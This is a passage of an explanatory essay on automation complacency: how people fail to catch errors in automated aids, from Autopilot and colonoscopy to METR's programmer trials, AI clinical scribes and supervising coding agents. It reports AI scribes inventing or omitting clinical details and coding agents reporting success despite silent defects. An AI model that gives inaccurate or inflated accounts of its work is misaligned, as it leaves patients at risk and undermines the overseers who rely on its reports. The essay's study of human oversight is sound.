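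In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a damaged highway barrier at Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and had relied too much on Autopilot. The US road-safety regulator, which closed a broader investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, counted 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, normally long enough to brake or steer away.

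These cases prove that complacency can kill people outside the laboratory. They can't show how common complacency is, because investigators don't study the journeys on which a driver looked up in time.

How much the driver still has to do seems to matter. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose systems stayed on when they made small steering corrections were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This matches the robotic-arm experiment, in which people who still had to steer did better when the guidance was wrong. But the finding comes from a survey, and careful drivers may prefer such systems.

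### Working without the aid again

Bainbridge also worried that people would lose skills they no longer used. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for small growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

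The study's design can't establish that the software caused the fall of six percentage points in three months, though it would be alarming if it had. The study had different patients in the two periods and no comparison clinics without the software. The doctors also became busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and a hurried doctor may find fewer growths.

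Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still below the rate before AI was introduced. Perhaps the software made up for only part of a loss of skill. The rate could also have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas or because the extra work made everyone less thorough.

Three months seems a short time for experts to lose their skill. If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching the whole screen and started waiting for a mark to appear. That would be closer to complacency than to the slow loss of skill Bainbridge described, and it might be quicker to reverse.

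### Measuring rare failures in real work

Expertise seems to protect people from some wrong advice, though even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the fake AI gave a wrong answer. The drivers' behavior suggests that high stakes alone don't prevent complacency. Competing tasks matter at work as they do in the laboratory, and workers may add their own when a machine frees them to. Experts can also gain from an aid in routine practice, as the MASAI screening trial found.

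Of the differences between experiments and real work, researchers know least about the failure rate. The fake AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, a rate no hospital would tolerate. Experts may be much less prepared for errors from an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases.

Rare failures are hard to study because observing enough of them takes many cases. Suppose experts catch 80% of an aid's errors and novices catch 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study needs about 40 errors in each group. That takes about 130 cases per group if the aid is wrong in 30% of cases, and about 40,000 if it is wrong once in 1,000. This is one reason why the aids in laboratory studies are made to fail so often.

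Employers could avoid this problem by planting known errors in ordinary work at a realistic rate and removing them before they reached a patient or a defendant. They would need to record whether the worker checked the evidence as well as whether they caught the error. Comparing how often workers checked the evidence with how often the stakes justified checking would answer Moray's objection. To test for lost skill, employers could switch the aid off on randomly chosen days and keep some similar workplaces without it.

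Some of the data needed to answer this question already exist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects data on licensed operators from both training scenarios and experiments. But crews in training expect something to go wrong, so their records may make them look more alert than they are on an ordinary night shift.

Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. If the assistant is wrong on about 7% of requirements there too, 300 cases would contain roughly 150 wrong recommendations, enough to measure how often court staff catch them. The study would not show how the same staff would treat an assistant that was almost never wrong.

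## Can training or design keep people checking?

An employer who wants people to check more can change their training or the aid. A check is worth making when *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*. Training can raise people's estimate of *p*, the chance that the aid is wrong. A better design can lower *c*, the effort of a check, or raise *d*, the chance that the check finds the error. Telling people to be careful doesn't directly change any of these.

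### Warnings and practice failures

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a Berlin experiment that shows how little a warning can achieve. In it, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps for fixing it. Students could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, but they also had two smaller tasks.

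The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the others. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced misses in training.

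The students quickly learned that the aid could miss faults, but they still trusted its diagnoses. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, only 22% of the warned students overlooked it, so they had learned about as much from one real miss as the others had from the training. On the last fault, the aid sounded its alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of students followed it, with no real difference between the groups.

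Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses. This made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't make them watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. Trainers therefore need to demonstrate each kind of failure that matters. For example, a captioner who has practised on garbled names may still not suspect a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

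*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how well meeting one wrong diagnosis protects people against the next. In the same kind of simulation, the aid gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It gave all 88 a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the other 44 (5%). All the students had first passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, which may be why far fewer followed wrong advice than in the 2008 experiment.

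Eleven students in all followed the wrong diagnosis. Five of them had looked at every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw.

The longest sessions took about two hours, so the experiment can't show how long the lesson lasts, and people whose aid fails once a year have much longer to forget it. The two students who erred despite an early failure had both seen 20 correct diagnoses since, while none of the 22 who had seen only five made the error. The lesson may have started to fade, or the difference may be chance.

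### Taking the task back

Employers can reinforce training by having people do the automated task themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation where people flew and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. All groups were poor at catching the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring badly did so. Both groups caught significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes.

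This remedy can take little extra time. In the earlier example, a captioner takes two and a half hours to correct a lecture with 5% errors. Typing a tenth of it from scratch would add about eight minutes and keep up the captioner's typing skill. But it would not be worthwhile where the machine is much more accurate than the person, because the manual periods would add errors. Hilburn, in a chapter on adaptive automation, also notes that the evidence of benefits comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks, so the benefits may not extend to correcting text.

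Making the aid's reliability vary might also keep people alert, since people in the 1993 experiment caught 82% of failures when reliability changed and 33% when it didn't. But the designer would have to make the aid worse to do this. Suppose an aid misses one problem in 1,000 and the operator catches a third of those misses, so fewer than one problem in 1,000 gets through. If the designer makes the aid miss one problem in ten for half of the time, it will miss about 50 in 1,000 overall. An operator who catches 82% of those will let about nine through.

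### Planting errors

Planting errors, which software later removes, lets people encounter more failures without making the aid worse. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and the aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases. The reviewer will encounter about one real error in a working week. If the employer also plants an error in one of every 100 cases, the reviewer will encounter two more a day and can be told about any they miss. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

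The failure-training experiments suggest that planting errors could help keep people checking machine output, but they didn't test this. *EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors only to measure checking. Experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The experts often left their own ratings unchanged even when they disagreed with the AI.

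The experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. Replacing every rating they disagreed with would have improved accuracy only if more than about 19% of the AI's ratings were wrong. This generously assumes that whenever they replaced a wrong rating, they chose the right one. An employer who rewards people for catching planted errors may also encourage them to reject good work, so it would be wise to count those rejections too.

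### Explanations

Many designers hoped that explanations would help people notice bad advice, since a nonsensical explanation should make them suspicious. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,626 online workers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). The tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly copying it wouldn't be the best strategy.

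Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced its verdict on a review. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% when people also saw the highlighted words. The other tasks showed no clear benefit from explanations either.

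Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains when it was right roughly offset the losses when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so perhaps the AI's mistakes were obvious enough to make participants wary. Explanations written by a person were no more effective than the software's, although participants found them more useful.

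A highlighted "delicious" shows why a program classified a beer review as positive, but someone still has to read the review to know whether the program was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations are useful when they let people verify the answer. In its example, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations show perfectly which answers are right. A person who is right 80% of the time alone can accept the good answers and work out the rest, and so reach

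0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

Even a very unreliable aid of this kind can't make anyone less accurate, though reading its useless suggestions would waste a lot of time. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this ideal, and the quotations that helped fact-checkers were a weaker version of it. Diagnoses can seldom be checked so directly.

### Answering before seeing the advice

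Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. Usually the person has to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

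A trial published in November 2026 is much less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI assisting them had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

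Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. People who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. On the last ten sounds they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though that gap by itself could be due to chance. The initial answers of those who had to answer first stayed about as accurate throughout, so they must have given up many correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

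Deferring to the AI was reasonable on any single sound, given what the researchers had told people. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and that their errors are unrelated. They would disagree when only the AI is right (0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of sounds) or only the doctor is right (0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%), so the doctor should expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements.

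The number of disagreements was the clue that something was wrong. This doctor should expect to disagree with the AI on about two in ten sounds, but would disagree on eight if the AI were always wrong. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. In the group that answered first, confidence in initial answers fell even though accuracy didn't. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted themselves instead of the AI.

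Real malfunctions may be easier or harder to notice than this one. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order. For the last ten sounds, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different one to give a further warning, so the results for those sounds don't reflect the AI's errors alone.

Software could count the disagreements for the doctor. A hospital that records people's answers before they see the AI's has the data it needs, and could investigate when disagreements suddenly rise. Forcing people to answer first might be more useful for this kind of monitoring than for improving each decision. It also adds a lot of work, because people have to do the whole task before they get any help. A captioner would have to type the entire lecture before seeing the AI's draft.

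### Showing where the doubt is

An aid can save people effort by showing which of its outputs most need checking. A *graded alarm* does this by distinguishing strong evidence of a problem from weak evidence. The screening aid from the beginning could use both of its possible thresholds at once:

| Signal | Real problem | No problem | Share with a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | 14 | 10 | 58% |
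| "Possible" | 5 | 39 | 11% |
| Silent | 1 | 931 | 0.1% |

The operator can respond to the 24 "probable" alarms immediately and check the other 44 when there is time. If all 68 alarms are the same, an operator tired of false alarms may ignore every one.

Experiments support graded advice less strongly than the arithmetic does. Wickens and Colcombe tried a three-level alert in their cockpit experiments and found no benefit over a two-level one, and graded advice made no clear difference in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's answer and confidence figure did better than the AI alone or people alone, but they had no group that saw the answer without the figure. Some participants used the figure sensibly. One accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%, which works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

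In text, the equivalent is to highlight doubtful words. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with professional translators correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. For the main experiment, they divided 24 translators into four groups. One group saw no highlights, and two saw highlights on words that software rated as doubtful, with a different kind of software for each group. The fourth saw highlights on passages that other professionals had already chosen to change, which was meant to show the best that highlighting could do.

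No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster. Most translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them than without them on medical texts, but faster on social media posts. The researchers suspect that translators stopped to look up highlighted medical terms but could fix slips of style quickly. Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less.

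The results for serious errors were better. The researchers had planted 13 of these, for example by changing a number or adding a "not", and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of them. But each condition had only six translators, which gave 78 chances to catch an error.

The translators mostly thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the highlights distracting because they often marked correct text. Others noticed errors that weren't highlighted and went back to checking every sentence. They had good reason to, since even the highlights based on other professionals' changes covered only about half of the text that translators edited. Highlights save little effort if translators still have to read everything.

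### Are cheaper checks the answer?

Making checking easier has produced some of the best results, notably with the highlighted maze routes and the quotations that law students used to review court cases. Warnings and cognitive forcing, which demand more checking without making it easier, did badly in the Berlin experiment and the heart-sound trial. The 2021 forcing experiment is evidence against this pattern.

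An explanation has to be quick to read and also help people check the AI's answer. People could test the maze routes against the maze and the court quotations against the case file. The highlighted words in the beer reviews were easy to read but didn't help, because they couldn't show whether the AI was right.

Failure training can reduce errors without making checks easier or simply demanding more of them. In the life-support simulation, the readings took as many clicks after a failure as before, yet an early wrong diagnosis cut later errors from 20% to 5%. It presumably made people think another error was more likely, or read what they clicked on more carefully. Manual practice and planted errors might work in a similar way.

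These experiments used different tasks and people, so their results don't show which remedies work better. The maze study comes closest to a direct comparison, and there the highlighted route seemed to help more than the larger bonus. But the captioner needs both better design and training. Software that replays the sound of any word with one click would make "ten tablets" quick to check, but the captioner has to suspect the word before clicking on it. Practice with plausible wrong numbers might teach the captioner to suspect such words.

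## Is time still saved when the machine drafts programs and clinical notes?

A captioner gets the machine's draft without effort and can check it against the recording. A programmer using an AI has to describe the task, wait for the code and then judge it, often with nothing to compare it with. The break-even reasoning from transcription still applies, but it now has to include the time and effort spent getting the draft.

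Suppose a piece of code takes 10 minutes to write by hand. The programmer accepts 44% of the AI's drafts and spends 2 minutes tidying each accepted draft. An accepted draft saves 8 minutes and a rejected one saves nothing, so the average saving is 0.44 × 8, or about 3.5 minutes per draft. The AI saves time only if asking for a draft, waiting for it and reading it take less than that in total.

### Sixteen programmers in early 2025

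The best-known test of this is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. They measured the time to finish tasks chosen beforehand, so AI could not look useful merely by producing more code.

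| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been small. The programmers misjudged how AI affected their time. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, someone who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe that the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. Yet the programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

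An earlier trial had found that programmers finished 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI that suggests code. Everyone in that trial wrote the same simple web server and could easily check a draft by running the automatic tests it had to pass. The code didn't have to fit into an existing project.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see what the programmers were doing. When AI was allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

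Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the programmers' time, or about 11 minutes of the 119-minute task, and waiting took 4%, or about 5 minutes. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes the slowdown to reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code. But 11 minutes of review and cleanup can't explain 19 extra minutes, especially as the AI must also have saved some typing. Writing instructions and idling took up some of the rest, and perhaps testing code that the programmers later threw away did too.

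The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's drafts. One spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand. The transcribers in the Mechanical Turk study were similarly slow to delete their bad drafts.

The programmers don't seem to have been complacent. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and all said they had to change some of it. They also knew unwritten details of their projects, such as why an odd-looking line was needed to keep older software working. The AI lacked this information, so the programmers had to catch the resulting mistakes. The slowdown was greater on familiar kinds of tasks, which they could presumably code quickly by hand.

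### The follow-up

The 19% figure describes tools from February to June 2025 and is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero change.

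METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Pay for participants had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

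An invented example shows how much leaving tasks out of an experiment could change its result. A programmer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts three of them to 20 minutes each and the other seven to 96, saving 27% of the total time. If the programmer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the experiment, the researchers will find a saving of 4%.

A reanalysis of the data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. They probably expected even larger time savings on the tasks they held back.

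Measuring the time spent on each task also became harder because some programmers started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while it ran. They lost little time waiting, but it was no longer clear how many minutes to count toward each.

METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it could not say by how much. Programmers' own estimates are much higher than the measured ones. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The trial found a slowdown during a period that included March 2025, although the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake.

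The value AI adds can differ a lot from the time it saves. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that without AI, engineers would have built less, or something different. The hours needed to reproduce AI-assisted work by hand are therefore an upper limit on the time AI saved.

### Notes written from recorded consultations

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. Unlike dictation software, it selects what goes in the note.

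*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual methods. Doctors given a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time per note than those using their usual methods. Doctors given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no clear saving in time.

These savings are small in absolute terms. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds, and by 18 seconds in the comparison group. The saving from the scribe was therefore 23 seconds per note, averaged over all visits. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds per note in them, though doctors may have picked the visits that suited it.

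Lobentanzer notes that Microsoft had advertised an average saving of 5 minutes per encounter for DAX. The UCLA doctors took less than 5 minutes to write a whole note, so the advertised figure can only be right if it includes time saved on other work.

A trial in Wisconsin found a larger effect. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on 66 doctors and other practitioners who were randomly assigned to start using a scribe in one of three waves. With a few extreme values removed, time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, but this could have been chance. The practitioners used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, far more than at UCLA, which may explain much of the difference.

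Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied records from 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, a fall of about 10%. Those who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes. Most adopters had chosen to have a scribe, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but the saving is close to Wisconsin's.

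### What the doctor still has to read

A small simulation suggests why the savings aren't larger. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine family doctors seeing actors who played patients.

| Average time per encounter | Without a scribe | With a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and handwriting | 329 seconds | 100 seconds |
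| From end of conversation to finished note | 155 seconds | 209 seconds |
| Whole encounter | 923 seconds | 861 seconds |

The paper reports a 69% reduction in "documentation time", but that measure leaves out the time spent reading the draft. The doctors wrote for nearly four minutes less, but the whole encounter was only about one minute shorter. Both that difference and the rise in the second row could be due to chance. The doctors always saw the patients in the same order, which may have affected the comparison.

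Doctors have good reason to read the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had doctors rate 356 drafts from a 2024 pilot in California. In 18% the scribe had left out something the doctor would have included, in 11.5% it had made something up, and in 9.3% it had misreported or misattributed something from the visit. About one draft in 19 had an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain.

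Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the doctor has to remember what the patient said. Doctors made half of the ratings at least 3.9 hours after the visit, so they may have missed some omissions. Newer AI scribes may make fewer errors than the one in this pilot.

An extra minute of reading that catches 80% of the serious errors is worthwhile if such an error does more harm than losing roughly 24 minutes of work (1 minute divided by 0.053 serious errors per note × 0.8). A wrong drug dose could easily do that much harm. But an extra minute per note would use up most of the 78 seconds that Nabla may have saved in each visit. A doctor who reads less carefully can keep the full saving, while the patient bears most of the risk.

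The doctors in the California pilot changed a median of 9% of the words, but the average for individual doctors ranged from 2% to 69%. They left 15% of the notes untouched, but may have read those and found them correct. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that edits in 200 encounters mostly concerned clinical facts, such as tests, symptoms and prescriptions, and much less often style. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians in specialties with complicated diagnoses or close legal scrutiny reported more work restoring missing details, and some used the scribe only for the sections they found reliable.

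### Why people feel they save more than they do

Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 doctors in which 86.5% thought a scribe had reduced their documentation time. Doctors who thought so were no more likely to have saved time than the others. One reason is that people, like the transcribers with bad drafts, don't find out how long the same work would have taken by hand.

They may also be judging effort instead of time. At UCLA, the doctors with DAX did not clearly save time, but they reported less exhaustion and a workload 40 points lower on a 400-point scale. In Wisconsin, burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-institution study, said in a Mass General Brigham release that such modest time savings probably don't fully explain changes in burnout. Listening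 to a patient without typing may be more pleasant. Some of METR's programmers also found that working with AI required less effort, even though it took longer.

The evidence on burnout is still uncertain. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no comparison group. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout. Everyone in the trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people pleased with a new tool may answer more positively for a while. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, concluded that a future study could plausibly find no benefit.

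Reported and logged time savings sometimes differ partly because they measure different things. In the *Ambulatory Setting* study, most doctors reported saving hours per week, while computer logs showed savings of 13.6 minutes per day, or just over an hour across five days. The logs covered only frequent users' time writing notes, whereas the survey covered everyone's work outside clinic hours.

People don't always overestimate the benefit, either. In the Copilot trial, programmers guessed that they had gained about 35%, less than the measured 56%.

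### Doing, checking and getting it wrong

The results are easier to compare by how much time and effort the work takes by hand, how much it takes to check a draft, and how much harm a missed error causes.

| | Doing it by hand | Checking the draft | An error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture transcript | Hours of typing | Listening to the whole recording | Usually minor, occasionally dangerous |
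| Simple program with ready-made tests | Nearly 3 hours | Running the tests | Minor in an experiment |
| Change to a large, familiar program | Quick for an expert | Reading every line with the project's unwritten rules in mind | Could affect many users |
| Clinical note | Under 5 minutes | Reading it and remembering what is missing | Could harm a patient |

A machine draft saves the most time when the task is slow to do by hand and the draft is quick to check. METR's first trial was nearly the opposite, because the experts worked fast and their standards made checking slow. A clinical note takes so little time to write that even a perfect AI scribe could save only a few minutes per visit.

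Better AI affects how much drafting time is saved as well as the number of errors, because people can give it bigger jobs. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the programmer could spend another 17 hours checking and still finish sooner. This is probably the strongest reason to expect larger savings in programming than in note-writing. But a missed error can also do more harm in a bigger job, and a large program has many more places where an error could be missed.

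### When someone else does the checking

METR's first trial counted the hours of the programmer who wrote each change, but not those of the reviewer. On these projects, another programmer usually reviews a change before it is merged. If AI saves the writer 20 minutes but adds 25 minutes to the review, the team loses 5 minutes even though the writer's recorded time falls.

When programmers submit more code, reviewers have more to check. Lobentanzer cites field experiments in which programmers with Copilot submitted 13 to 22% more changes per week at Microsoft and 8 to 9% more at Accenture, though the estimates were imprecise. Unless each change became easier to review, the reviewers' work must have grown by about as much. The changes may also have become longer. In METR's trial, programmers wrote 47% more code for tasks of the same expected length when they could use AI, though this difference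 could be due to chance. A programmer who submits AI code without reading it leaves all the checking to the reviewer, who often knows less about what the code was meant to do.

An AI scribe can shift the work of checking notes from an assistant to the doctor. Some hospitals employ human scribes, who draft notes and correct their own mistakes before the doctor sees them. The emergency-medicine review describes a pilot in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 adults in a shift would spend 50 more minutes on notes. The hospital may still save money, because it no longer pays the human scribe. In Wisconsin, the number of practitioners using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million.

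A doctor can also end up reviewing a consultation they did not conduct. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI interviewed simulated patients and wrote notes for a supervising doctor to approve. The supervisors believed 40% of the sections they reviewed needed an edit for a clinically significant reason. Independent judges found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. Many of the edits only shortened the notes, which were longer than those written by people and so took longer to read.

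## Do people catch the errors of AI agents they supervise?

People who supervise AI agents often have no recording or first-hand memory to compare the work with, unlike a captioner, who can replay the lecture, or a doctor, who took part in the consultation that a machine-written note describes. An *agent* is a program that carries out a job in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it, with little direction. A person may approve its actions one at a time, accept the finished work at the end, or do both.

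In Skitka's flight simulator, students could compare the aid's advice with gauges that were always right. A programmer who reviews an agent's code may have only a description of what the code should do, and has to think of a case where the code would do something else. The programmer also has far more to read, because an agent can produce plans, commands and files faster than anyone can follow. The result usually looks complete, because the program runs and the agent reports success even if the code contains a *silent defect*, an error that no failed test or warning reveals.

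### Thirty-six programmers and a missing refund

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks. In each, a coding agent wrote a function, and the participant had to run an automatic check before handing it in. The researchers arranged for the agent's first version to be correct in two tasks, to have an obvious defect that failed the check in two, and to have a silent defect that passed the check in two. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done.

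One task was to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but were better at recognising and fixing the defects. The feedback probably helped, much as experiencing failures in training helped the engineering students in Berlin. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Programmers at work may never hear about a silent defect they missed, or may hear months later.

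The researchers traced what people did in all 71 tasks:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed the defect | 28 |
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Had evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The hard part of catching errors was thinking of the right test. In 29 of the 43 failures, people never tested anything specific to the task. On the main route to a fix, people who had produced evidence of the defect recognised it 30 times out of 35. A general check may have a close to zero chance of catching the error (*d* in the rule for when a check is worth making), but it still takes time and can leave people feeling that they have checked.

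That may help explain their confidence. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed after the feedback, from 4.17 to 4.09. Some participants said they had checked less because little was at stake. That may have been sensible, but it doesn't explain why participants were still so confident just after learning they had failed.

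People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. (Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.)

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so another five minutes of checking would not necessarily have caught the missed defects. Most people also missed a well-hidden defect despite spending longer on the task. They fixed the refund defect in 75% of cases and spent about 6 minutes on that task. They spent nearly 9 minutes on a task about overlapping class times, but only one person in twelve fixed the defect, where the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

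Programming skill seems to have helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

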